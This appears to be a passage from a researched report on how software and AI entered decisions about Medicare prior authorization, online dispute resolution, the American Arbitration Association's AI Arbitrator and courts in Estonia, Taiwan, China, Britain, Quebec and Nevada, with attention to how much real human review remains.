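Many answers took much longer than 72 hours. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to the records EFF published in September 2026. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent letters about problems to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent none. The two companies whose replies are public mostly blamed a rushed start. In Washington, 16 hospitals told their state association in April that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

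At least some of the harm in Ohio seems to have come from poor administration rather than faulty AI judgments. Innovaccer, the state's contractor, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request in the meantime. Yet in March, Ohio doctors complained of waiting weeks for answers and of patients in pain.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These numbers are hard to interpret. CMS picked services that it thought doctors overused, so many refusals could be a sign that it was right, but they could equally come from careless reviewers or the payment formula.

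A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* offers better evidence of WISeR's effect. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarised their results for the first six months in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services fell by 22% in those states and 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the drop.

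The effect faded between the first and second quarters, and the researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients missed would have been wasteful. The comparison also measures WISeR as a whole, including the requirement to ask permission, which might have reduced treatment even if human reviewers had done all the work.

### Laws that require a human refusal

Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse care on that ground. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post, lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone can't refuse a request.

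All three of those states are in WISeR, but state insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare, which is a federal programme. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage and for employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan. These state laws therefore protect fewer patients than they might appear to.

A signature requirement would not have changed PxDx much either, since doctors were already signing the refusals. The law must also say what the doctor has to do before signing, such as opening the patient's file. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to meet the state's existing requirement to assess each case objectively and flexibly. The Senate subcommittee wanted insurers to adopt rules to stop predictive software from unduly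 influencing reviewers, because even honest reviewers may be pressured to follow it.

### How refusals spread from small bills to care

Insurers first delegated the payment of small, routine claims, and machines made many of those decisions. Cigna extended this delegation from paying such claims to refusing them. The stakes were higher in post-acute care and WISeR because insurers and contractors could refuse treatment before patients received it, though people still made the final decision on refusals.

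At Cigna, automatic payment and automatic refusal are linked fairly directly. PxDx targeted small claims of the kind the company had been paying without review, and it used the same diagnosis and treatment codes that make automatic payment possible. Muney said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, so the idea also moved between companies with the people who built it.

Private insurers' use of AI also seems to have helped lead to WISeR. According to Hanson, CMS noted in its invitation to companies that Medicare Advantage plans already used AI to streamline reviews, and it wanted applicants with experience using such technology, including in work for other insurers.

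There is much less reason to think that automatic payment of small claims led to nH Predict. Insurers had been expanding prior authorization since the 1980s to control costs, and nursing stays are an obvious target for savings whether or not insurers automate payment for blood tests.

Nobody outside Cigna examined PxDx before it started. A former executive said some colleagues thought it might be in a legal grey area, but that the company's lawyers approved it. WISeR got more scrutiny. CMS announced it six months before it started and set it up as a trial in selected states, and 42 members of the House of Representatives sent a letter about it in July 2025, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

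CMS could create WISeR without a vote in Congress. It waived the legal limits on prior authorization under its power to test new payment models, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* explains. In May 2026, four months after the programme began, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress.

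Congress has not stopped WISeR so far. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. In June a Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding it as part of a spending bill, but the bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary law that expires on 11 December 2026. CMS was considering a larger programme before WISeR had begun. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services CMS might add.

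## Online disputes over money, from eBay to the AI Arbitrator

Private disputes over money depend more on agreement than Medicare reviews in the WISeR states, where patients had no say in whether a technology company reviewed their treatment. Buyers and sellers accept eBay's dispute rules when they open an account, and a builder can choose whether to let an AI system draft the ruling on an unpaid bill. Online procedures for such disputes go back more than 25 years, long enough to see where they spread and what changed when they spread.

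### How eBay settles a dispute

eBay started with a human mediator. In 1999 the online marketplace let researchers from the University of Massachusetts offer its users mediation by email, and one mediator took on about 200 disputes in two weeks. That approach could never have kept up with eBay's growth, so the company turned to software.

Suppose an eBay buyer pays $60 for headphones that never arrive. The buyer picks the problem from a short list and says how they want it resolved. The software sends the complaint to the seller with the usual options for responding, such as providing a tracking number or refunding the money. Many disputes end here, because the tracking record settles the matter or the seller would rather pay than argue. If the two can't agree within a few days, either can ask eBay to decide.

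Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, cites eBay in arguing for digital justice. He says it handles about 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90% of them without human intervention, which would still leave about six million for staff. The 90% includes disputes that the buyer and seller settled themselves through the software, so a machine decided a smaller share. Above the Law's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* refers to an "AI bot" that resolves eBay disputes, but the 60 million figure dates back to around 2010, when the system was mostly menus, deadlines and fixed rules.

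eBay can enforce the result because it controls the payment. It can refund the buyer and recover the money from the seller, and a seller who resists may lose the account. Someone who wins in a small claims court may have to send bailiffs to collect. The control over payment makes eBay's procedure quick and cheap, but it also means that a seller who loses wrongly is already out of pocket and has to decide whether $60 is worth a lawsuit.

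### The designers take their software to courts

Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute resolution, left in 2011 and founded Modria with a colleague, Chittu Nagarajan, to sell similar software to others. Local governments used it for appeals against property tax valuations. In the Netherlands, Modria helped build Rechtwijzer, a website that guided separating couples through a divorce agreement. Tyler Technologies, a large supplier of software to American courts, bought Modria in 2017 and offered its software for small debt and family cases.

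The people behind eBay's system reused its ideas and much of its technology in the later systems, so it almost certainly helped to cause them. The later systems also handled more serious matters, such as divorce settlements, which affect people's homes and children.

However, the software had less power in its new settings. A court could use it to collect documents and pass offers back and forth, but could not use it to take money from a debtor's account, as eBay could, and a judge still had to decide any case that the parties did not settle. Rechtwijzer closed in 2017 because too few couples used it to cover its costs. In these cases, the software did not gain authority by moving to more serious disputes, and it had to attract users, which it had not needed to do with eBay's captive users.

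### A tribunal that grew and kept its human judges

British Columbia, in western Canada, went further than most places by building a public tribunal around online procedure. The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016, first handling disputes between apartment owners and the bodies that run their buildings. In 2017 it added small claims of up to C$5,000.

Suppose water from the flat above ruins someone's ceiling. The tribunal's Solution Explorer, a free online guide, asks the owner simple questions, explains the law that seems to apply and offers a template for a letter to the neighbour. If the letter doesn't work, the owner can file a claim online and try to negotiate. A case manager then tries to help them settle. If that fails, a tribunal member reads the written evidence and gives a decision with reasons. The winner can enforce the decision through a court.

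The Solution Explorer can influence people, because someone who reads that the law is against them may give up. But it follows paths that lawyers helped to write, and it doesn't recommend an outcome to the tribunal member.

In April 2019 the province let the tribunal decide motor injury claims of up to C$50,000, ten times its limit for ordinary small claims. The tribunal could also decide whether an injury was "minor", a finding that capped compensation for pain and suffering at C$5,500. For someone with lasting neck pain, that finding could matter more than who caused the crash.

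The government extended the tribunal to injury claims mainly to spend less on lawsuits, after the province's public car insurer lost about C$1.3 billion in the 2017–18 financial year. That financial pressure would have existed without the tribunal. But having a working online tribunal made it much easier to take these claims out of the courts, so starting with small disputes probably contributed to the extension.

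The province's trial lawyers, whose members earn fees from injury lawsuits, challenged the new powers under section 96 of Canada's Constitution Act, which reserves certain core functions for superior court judges. They won in the British Columbia Supreme Court in 2021 and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2022. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case. The legislature had debated the change before it took effect, but the courts reviewed it afterwards.

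That lawsuit was about which humans should decide injury claims. The tribunal had been given larger claims and more serious matters, but it had not reduced human review, and it doesn't appear to have handed any decisions to software since. In 2024 it began hearing cases about intimate images shared without consent, and human members decide those cases too.

British Columbia is better evidence against the feared progression to machine authority than for it. Its online tribunal has grown in scope, but after ten years of using software at the start of cases, it still does not use software to decide them. One reason may be that the law gives the decision to appointed members, as it does at England's parking tribunal. The province has abolished most injury lawsuits for crashes since May 2021 in favour of fixed benefits, so the tribunal's injury work has shifted towards disputes about those benefits.

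### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), by contrast, has given software a part in the decision itself. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept the ruling, or award, of a neutral person. The AAA, a not-for-profit body, has organised arbitrations since 1926.

In September 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) announced an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, 2025). The AAA and QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and then refined it with expert-labelled examples.

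Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for drywall work, and the main contractor refuses to pay because some of the walls were crooked. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor pays $2,500 to file, and the contractor has ten business days to accept or refuse the AI process. If the contractor accepts, each side uploads its arguments, documents and legal authorities.

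The AI summarises these submissions, and each party can correct the summary of its own case. The AI then prepares a timeline and a list of the main issues, which the parties can comment on. It also picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster, but either party can object, for example if the arbitrator seems biased.

Next, the AI analyses the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. It might find that the contractor owes the $40,000 less $9,000 for repairs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments, so the arbitrator has about a week to review the AI's analysis and draft.

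The parties can check the AI's summaries, which is an improvement on most automated systems. If the AI had missed a photograph of the crooked walls, the contractor would have a chance to notice before anyone relied on the summary. Someone facing a Robodebt demand had no comparable way to see how the software had treated their income.

But that check doesn't extend to the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, which the parties never see, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. If the AI described the photograph correctly but gave it too little weight, only the human arbitrator could catch the mistake.

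### Who makes the decision

The AAA's descriptions of the AI's role don't quite agree. On its website, the AAA describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries, and insists that only the human arbitrator decides. But under the rules, both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed and finalises.

Formally, this is a machine-assisted decision. How much the human contributes depends on how carefully the arbitrator works, and the fee limits the time available. The $2,500 covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. An arbitrator who charged $400 an hour would use up the whole fee in just over six hours, before the AAA had covered any of its own costs. The arbitrator could still read every document and work through the case from the beginning, but that would remove much of the saving the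 AI is supposed to provide.

Outsiders will find it hard to learn what arbitrators do with the drafts. The AAA keeps cases confidential, and the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify in any related lawsuit. After the award, a party can ask the arbitrator to correct a calculation or a typing error but not to reconsider the result. The law firm Travers Smith suggested that parties would be interested to know whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. Even an overall rate would help. If arbitrators changed the outcome in one draft out of ten, that would be some evidence of real review, while a rate near zero could mean either that the drafts were excellent or that the arbitrators were inattentive.

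### Savings measured before there were customers

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI Arbitrator costs 35–45% less and resolves disputes 20–25% faster than ordinary documents-only arbitration. The AAA's *2025 Annual Report* attributes these figures to "early testing". They can't have come from real awards, because there were none when the AAA first published them.

The AAA's other estimates vary. Above the Law reported that Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, had earlier predicted savings of 30–50% in cost and 25–35% in time. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) gives the AAA's projection that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a reduction of 40–50%, about twice what the AAA advertises.

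The rules also limit how much time faster AI analysis can save. The respondent has ten business days to answer, then the claimant has ten to submit evidence, the respondent ten to reply and the claimant ten to make a final reply. If everyone uses the full time, these steps take eight weeks, before the parties comment on the summaries and the arbitrator reviews the draft. A case can reach an award in 30 days only if the parties hurry or the count starts later.

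By December 2026 the AAA's website was advertising the same savings for commercial cases as for construction cases, although its FAQ still linked the results to construction disputes. The test results may well apply to commercial cases too, but a dispute over a software licence involves different documents and law from one over drywall.

### One case on the docket

When the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched the AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025, it promised to expand the system to more industries, more types of case and larger claims (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). But in February 2026 McCormack said that the system had "officially one case on its docket" (Maclachlan, *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?*, 2026).

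| Date | Scope the AAA offered | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Two-party, documents-only construction cases | Launch |
| February 2026 | The same | One case |
| March 2026 | The same | No award yet |
| Early December 2026 | Commercial cases added | The AAA appears to have published no total |

In mid-May 2026, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) still described the tool as limited to construction, but by early December it had opened to commercial cases. For comparison, businesses filed 11,983 cases against each other with the AAA in 2025, or about a thousand a month.

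Quinn Emanuel partly attributes the slow start to the need for both sides to agree. A subcontractor waiting for $40,000 has good reason to want a quick ruling, but the contractor who may have to pay might prefer a slow one. Rivals have not rushed to copy the system either. In Maclachlan's article, an executive at Judicate West, another arbitration company, said there was "more concern ... than usage" about AI as a decision-maker, though parties might try it for disputes under $100,000.

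To overcome this reluctance, the AAA offers a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party upload its side of a dispute and receive a non-binding decision from the same AI. According to Quinn Emanuel, the AAA hopes that trying the tool with little at stake will make people less sceptical before they commit to it in a real case. The AAA is deliberately using practice to build trust, whereas critics fear that people will get used to machines through minor decisions without noticing.

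It is less clear that practice has this effect. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Despite the title, experience may not have caused this difference, because people who already trusted AI would also be more likely to use it. Separating the two explanations would require a study that gives AI tools to a randomly chosen group of arbitrators and compares their views with those of the other arbitrators a year later.

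### Plans for insurance, consumers and employees

The AAA has named several larger areas for the AI Arbitrator. Above the Law mentioned insurance, particularly the many small disputes between health insurers and the doctors they pay. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that the AAA expected to extend it to consumer and employment law eventually.

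The AI Arbitrator could handle far more cases if the AAA extended it to insurance. More than 511,000 of the roughly 580,000 cases filed with the AAA in 2025 concerned New York's no-fault car insurance, in which an injured person's own insurer pays the medical bills no matter who caused the crash. Many of these cases come from clinics that the insurer refused to pay in full. The AAA already uses AI to index the documents, but it does not seem to have announced plans for the AI Arbitrator to decide the cases. If it did decide them, the insurer's agreement to arbitrate would not be needed, because New York law lets the claimant choose arbitration and obliges the insurer to take part.

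The AAA announced its plans for larger cases before the AI Arbitrator had decided any small ones, so the plans were not a gradual response to good results. British ministers likewise planned to add offences to automatic conviction before anyone had used it. Andrew Barton, the vice president in charge, told Akin that the AAA saw the AI Arbitrator as "a platform, not a one-off tool". The first version still made it easier to extend the system to commercial cases, because the AAA had already paid for the software and established the rules. By February 2026 those rules applied to all two-party disputes on the AAA's platform and did not mention construction.

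The AAA announced the extension openly and has an internal committee to oversee its use of AI. It also tested the construction version with lawyers and arbitrators before the launch. But outsiders have no independent evaluation of the results, or even a count of awards, from which to judge whether the system was ready for commercial disputes. The AAA's rollout was better than that of Cigna's PxDx, which began in secret, but it fell well short of Virginia's pilot of risk scores at sentencing.

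People may carry the approach into public courts, as Modria's founders did. The AAA now owns ODR.com, a company that Rule ran after Modria, and is helping a Pennsylvania court with software for credit card debt cases. The software handles intake, scheduling and eligibility checks, and people provide the oversight. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, was due to leave the AAA on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. She is joining Clio, a legal AI company, to run its business with the judiciary, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

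### When agreement protects people

For now, the strongest limit on the AI Arbitrator is that either party can refuse it. If the drywall contractor refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator and the subcontractor gets the $2,500 back. An AAA official stressed at a 2025 webinar that nobody can be forced to use the system, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

This works well between companies of similar strength that meet repeatedly. A company's top lawyer told Stephen Embry, who wrote the Above the Law article, that she would let AI decide any case worth less than about $50,000 "in a heartbeat", because lawyers cost more than such cases were worth. An insurance executive suggested that AI could settle disputes between insurers over which of them should bear the cost of a claim. Each insurer would win some disputes and lose others, and neither policyholder would be affected.

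Smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the American Arbitration Association's commercial and construction cases, according to the association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*. A small drywall firm usually has to sign the main contractor's standard contract to get the job. If that contract names the AI Arbitrator, the firm agrees to use it before any dispute arises, probably without much thought.

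Consumers and employees have even less choice. A phone company can put an arbitration clause in terms that customers accept with one click, and an employer can put one in the forms a new worker signs on the first day. In 2018 Alexander Colvin, a labour relations scholar, estimated for the Economic Policy Institute that more than 60 million American workers were subject to such clauses. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly enforced them under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Courts can strike down a grossly unfair clause, but they rarely do so just because the weaker party could not negotiate.

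The AAA's current rules, read literally, would let a customer refuse the AI process even if the contract named it. That protection is significant, but the AAA can remove it, because the rules in force when someone files a case apply to it. A person who signs a contract in 2026 could therefore bring a claim in 2029 under rules that no longer allow a refusal. The company might also ask a court to hold the customer to the contract regardless of the AAA's rules. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements "according to their terms", though she doubts that an award with no human involvement would stand.

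The AAA could prevent much of this by promising that consumers and employees can always choose a human arbitrator after a dispute begins. It already reviews companies' consumer clauses and can refuse cases when a clause fails its fairness standards. But companies choose which arbitration body to name in their contracts and pay most of the fees in consumer cases, so a body that insisted on expensive human arbitrators might lose business to one that didn't.

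A consumer also couldn't count on a court to correct the result. Judges can set aside an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded the powers the parties granted, but they generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubted that even an invented legal citation would be enough on its own to set aside an award. A Canadian court has annulled an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, but American courts haven't settled whether such reliance is grounds for annulment.

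In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT without anyone's agreement to decide his dispute with the video game company Valve in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 without considering whether that was allowed. The court couldn't hear the case because it raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake was below the required $75,000.

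## Courts that automate simple cases and judges who use AI in any case

If the arbitrator in the Valve dispute did use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, no institution had to buy software, test it or pick suitable cases first. Courts have meanwhile been building their own systems, usually for cases they regard as simple, such as unpaid bills and delayed flights.

If the critics are right about these official systems, a court that started by automating cases about unpaid bills should later have automated more serious cases or checked the system's decisions less. A judge can use a chatbot on any case, however serious, even if the court has never automated anything.

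### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge". According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, for a system to decide claims of less than €7,000. The system would read the documents and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge.

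In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice denied that there had been a project "or even an ambition" to develop an AI judge. At the time, it was using machine learning for two court projects, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal details from judgments.

*Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023) describes a 2023 workshop where participants from Estonia's Supreme Court were broadly positive about digital tools, but some lower-court judges said that glitches made the tools less efficient than paper.

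Estonia has had a semi-automated procedure for undisputed debts since 2006. For example, a phone company claiming €300 from a former customer files its claim online, and software generates a payment order from the information the parties supply. Staff in one department of Pärnu County Court handle matters such as jurisdiction and whether the customer has received the papers. If the customer objects, the dispute can move to ordinary court proceedings. Otherwise the company gets an order that it can enforce like a judgment.

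Estonia's fast-track procedure covers claims up to €8,000, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). People who read the official description learn that their case is in a fast-track procedure, but are not expressly told that software helps produce the first decision.

This is close to a machine-made decision, but the software has very little to decide. Nobody weighs evidence, because the company doesn't submit any. The order becomes final because the customer doesn't object, much as a Dutch prosecutor's penalty becomes final when the suspect doesn't respond.

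Külli Luha, an analyst at the ministry, has published the results for 2025.

| Payment order cases concluded in 2025 | Debts | Child support |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 21,451 | 397 |
| Moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 | 344 |
| Dismissed | 750 | 12 |
| Closed | 4,236 | 179 |
| Total | 33,934 | 932 |

In Luha's figures, creditors got an order in 63% of debt cases, while parents got one in only 43% of child support cases. More than a third of the child support cases moved to ordinary proceedings, compared with 22% of the debt cases. Even a modest child support claim can be a large part of a household's income.

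### Estonian judges take cases back

Judges narrowed the use of Estonia's expedited payment order procedure nearly twenty years after it began. They concluded that it was unsuitable for consumer credit, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. In a consumer loan dispute, the court must check whether the lender acted responsibly, for example by examining whether the borrower could afford the loan, and it can't do that in a procedure without evidence.

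Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said, "We're just creating more debtors." The courts and the payment order department agreed to stop processing these claims for now. In 2025 the department concluded 58% fewer consumer credit claims than in 2023, and new payment order cases of all kinds fell by about a third in a year.

Since 2018, Estonian rules have barred payment orders for consumer claims with excessive late-payment interest or with credit costs above the legal limit. A program can check each condition by comparing two numbers. European Union case law on unfair contract terms requires more than these checks, and the payment order rules need amending to comply with it, according to a document from the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026).

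Human judges in the country most famous for its supposed robot judge took cases away from the automated procedure because the law required a judgment the procedure could not make.

Consumer credit still accounted for 4,145 of the ordinary lawsuits that district courts concluded in 2025, more than any other category and over a quarter of the total. Chief Justice Villu Kõve told parliament in June 2026 that civil cases had been getting slower for six years in a row. He said higher courts had become more demanding in some kinds of work, and gave mass consumer credit cases as an example.

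In *Ülevaade kohtukorralduse, õigusemõistmise ja seaduste ühetaolise kohaldamise kohta*, Kõve (2026) proposed, among other remedies, using AI for simpler, high-volume court work. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, by ministry adviser Margit Lauri, gives more detail. AI would check documents before they reach a judge, for example to see whether a lender had met its duties to a borrower. The next step would be for AI to prepare first drafts of judgments.

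Judges withdrew consumer loan cases from a simple program because it could not assess the lender's conduct, and officials now want a more capable program to help assess it. If they succeed, software will have moved from filling in an order to helping to judge whether a bank should have made a loan. The old procedure would have contributed to that change by giving lenders a cheap way to bring claims in bulk, which now add to the backlog in ordinary courts. Australia's computer matching created a backlog in a similar way.

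Estonia is openly planning to expand the use of AI in its courts. Under its court development plan for 2024–2030, AI would first handle translation, transcription and other routine tasks, then manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and draft decisions, especially in standardised cases. Judges would keep final responsibility.

Kõve also described a way to deal with a backlog without automation. On visits to Ireland and Norway, he learned that judges there hear simple cases one after another, sometimes in five minutes each, and reportedly as many as 140 in a day. Irish judges give brief oral reasons on the spot instead of written judgments. Kõve told parliament it was embarrassing to admit that a seemingly archaic hearing in a worn-out courthouse could work much better than Estonia's digital procedure.

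### Drafts before and after the judge decides

Airline passengers bring large numbers of nearly identical lawsuits in Frankfurt, which has one of Europe's busiest airports. EU law sets the compensation for a long delay mostly by flight distance, so the main dispute is often whether the airline had a valid excuse, such as a storm.

A Frankfurt court has tested a system called Frauke on these lawsuits. According to a legal researcher in the technology magazine Stuff, Frauke uses earlier cases and rulings to prepare standard passages for a judgment. The judge decides who wins and then assembles the written judgment from those passages, which saves a lot of typing.

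Taiwan's courts have piloted software that drafts the entire ruling, including the facts, the legal reasoning and the verdict. The judge then reviews the draft and can issue it with or without changes. A Taiwanese judge may therefore see a drafted verdict before forming a view, whereas a Frankfurt judge using Frauke decides before picking the text.

The Taiwanese tool also began with crimes, namely drink-driving and helping others commit fraud. Suppose someone let an acquaintance use their bank account, and a gang then used it to collect money from victims. The bank records would look much like those in hundreds of other cases, but guilt may depend on whether the account holder knew or suspected how the account was being used. A mistake could leave an innocent person with a criminal record.

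Taiwan therefore doesn't fit the feared progression from small disputes to serious ones well, because its courts tried AI drafts in criminal cases without first getting used to them in parking appeals. They seem to have chosen cases that were numerous and repetitive, as an overworked court might, and some of those were criminal. *Stuff* describes both the German and the Taiwanese systems as tests or pilots, so neither is yet an example of a court expanding a small system because it worked.

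The researcher in *Stuff* objects that people have to decide what counts as a simple case, and that disputes that look routine can have serious consequences for the person involved. Geoffrey Vos, the English judge who cites eBay as a model, has suggested that AI could make "broadly mechanical" decisions such as the amount of a pension or benefit, but Robodebt's averaging was mechanical in this sense too.

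### China's courts and the judge's assistant

China has applied AI to its courts on a much larger scale. It has had internet courts for online disputes since 2017 and an online platform for disputes about road accidents. Judges in Shenzhen use an AI-assisted trial system, and Chinese courts also use software to assist with criminal sentencing.

The systems for online shopping disputes and those for cases that can end in prison have an obvious common cause, although in that order they look like a steady progression from one to the other. In 2017, the year the first internet court opened, China's central government published a national AI plan that proposed using technology to reform the courts as a whole. Härmand (2023) writes in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that the plan was meant to strengthen the courts and reduce human error. A government with that ambition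 would probably have tried AI in criminal cases even without internet courts.

Härmand, the judge who later helped take loan claims out of Estonia's payment order procedure, also describes Xiaozhi, an assistant that Chinese judges use in disputes over consumer credit and private loans. Its role has grown within this one type of case. Xiaozhi began with tasks such as scheduling and transcribing hearings, identifying evidence and reviewing particular facts. In 2019 it gained the ability to link the evidence into a chain, ask questions about missing facts and formulate the judgment.

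Suppose a man lends a friend 50,000 yuan and later sues her for the money. She says she repaid 20,000 in cash. The judge's AI assistant lists the facts to clarify, puts the bank transfers and messages on a timeline, and drafts a judgment. If its list includes questions about cash payments, the judge may learn that a neighbour saw the friend hand over the money. If the list omits them, the cash may never appear on the timeline, and the draft will still look complete.

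The judge operates the assistant and still issues the judgment. But the descriptions Härmand found suggest that judges have little room to change its list of questions, and none of them specified its training data. Moving from transcribing a hearing to formulating the judgment substantially extends AI's role, even though the loans are no larger than before.

In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court adopted a rule that AI may not replace judges. The rule prohibits judgments made by AI, but a judge who signs nearly every AI-written draft unchanged has still not been replaced.

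In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses Chinese history to explain how someone can keep the right to decide while losing much of the power to do so. Emperors could not read every report from a large empire, so they relied on officials to sort and summarise them. Under the Tang dynasty, some court eunuchs started as messengers, then gained the authority to advance some reports and delay others. The emperor still made the final decisions, but the eunuchs influenced which matters he decided. Xiaozhi's move from clerical work to formulating judgments follows a similar path.

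Niu also tested part of this argument by comparing countries between 2016 and 2024. Those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. Niu suggests that efficient organisations deal with errors internally, so the public doesn't hear about them. That may be true, but well-run governments could also make fewer errors, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between these explanations.

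More useful evidence on Chinese courts would show how often judges depart from the software's drafts and whether this changes over time. American judges in Kentucky and Virginia went back to their own habits after a while, but Chinese judges might find that harder. Härmand saw indications that the AI systems are part of a wider reform to make individual judges more accountable, which was introduced because nobody was directly supervising their decisions. If superiors can see when a judge departs from the software, following it may be safer for the judge's career.

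### A tax judge who said he had used AI

Courts built or commissioned all of these systems for particular kinds of cases. A judge can use a general chatbot in any kind of case, for a summary in one and a legal argument in the next.

The tribunal judge in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax case, used AI fairly cautiously in deciding a procedural dispute about the disclosure of documents. He said in his decision that he had used AI to help summarise the material, that he had checked the summaries, and that the judgment was his own.

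A judge can easily confirm that each sentence in a summary is true, but must go back to the documents to find what it omits. If the judge is open about using the summary, a party can also look for omissions and raise them on appeal.

### An arbitrator's invented authorities

An arbitrator in Quebec went much further. Osman Health Centre, which housed adults under contracts with the province's public health agency, said the agency owed it money for services. The agency replied that Osman had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed and dismissed the claim.

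His analysis cited three court decisions, an academic article and an arbitration award, none of which existed. It also cited a real tribunal decision that did not support his point, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. His reasoning relied on no other authorities.

Osman and ARIHQ, the association representing such providers, asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and the court did so in April 2026 in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. The health agency had argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not conclude that Jeanniot had used AI. The court answered that in a civil case it only needed to find this more likely than not. Since every legal source behind the reasoning was false or irrelevant, it concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

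The court started from the old principle that "he who decides must hear", which the lawyer Barry Sookman quotes in a translated extract. Parties to an arbitration choose an arbitrator for his or her expertise and judgment. They are entitled to have that person consider their arguments and give reasons, because writing reasons forces a decision-maker to think the case through. The court also held that letting something else write the reasons violates the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations, which is meant to ensure that the award is the arbitrator's own opinion.

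The court accepted that an arbitrator may still use researchers, clerks and translators, and that a decision-maker may try out ideas on colleagues. Help becomes delegation when someone or something else takes over the reasoning and the writing. By this standard, the British tax judge's use of summaries looks acceptable, but signing a complete AI draft after a quick read would be hard to defend.

The annulment did not depend on the arbitrator being wrong about the deadline. The court considered the 90-day rule separately and found it valid, and an arbitrator's legal error was not a ground for annulment anyway. But the court thought the delegation had probably affected the result, because a proper check of the citations might have made the arbitrator reconsider. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

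The ruling has limits. The court said that minor use of AI, or use on a less important issue, might not justify annulment. It also left open whether a correct decision reached through a defective procedure could survive an ordinary appeal. A ruling that a judge had delegated to AI might therefore be upheld even if an arbitrator's would be annulled. The argument about choosing a particular arbitrator would also apply less neatly to the AI Arbitrator, because its users agree in advance that a machine will make a preliminary decision.

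Osman could prove its case because the citations were so bad. If the chatbot had cited real decisions accurately, the health centre would have had almost no evidence to show the court, even if the arbitrator had done no more thinking of his own. As AI models get better at research and make fewer obvious errors, this kind of delegation will probably become harder to detect.

### An American judge immune from a lawsuit

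In Nevada, a man sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI to rule in his case. Judges are normally immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious or mistaken ones. The man argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act.

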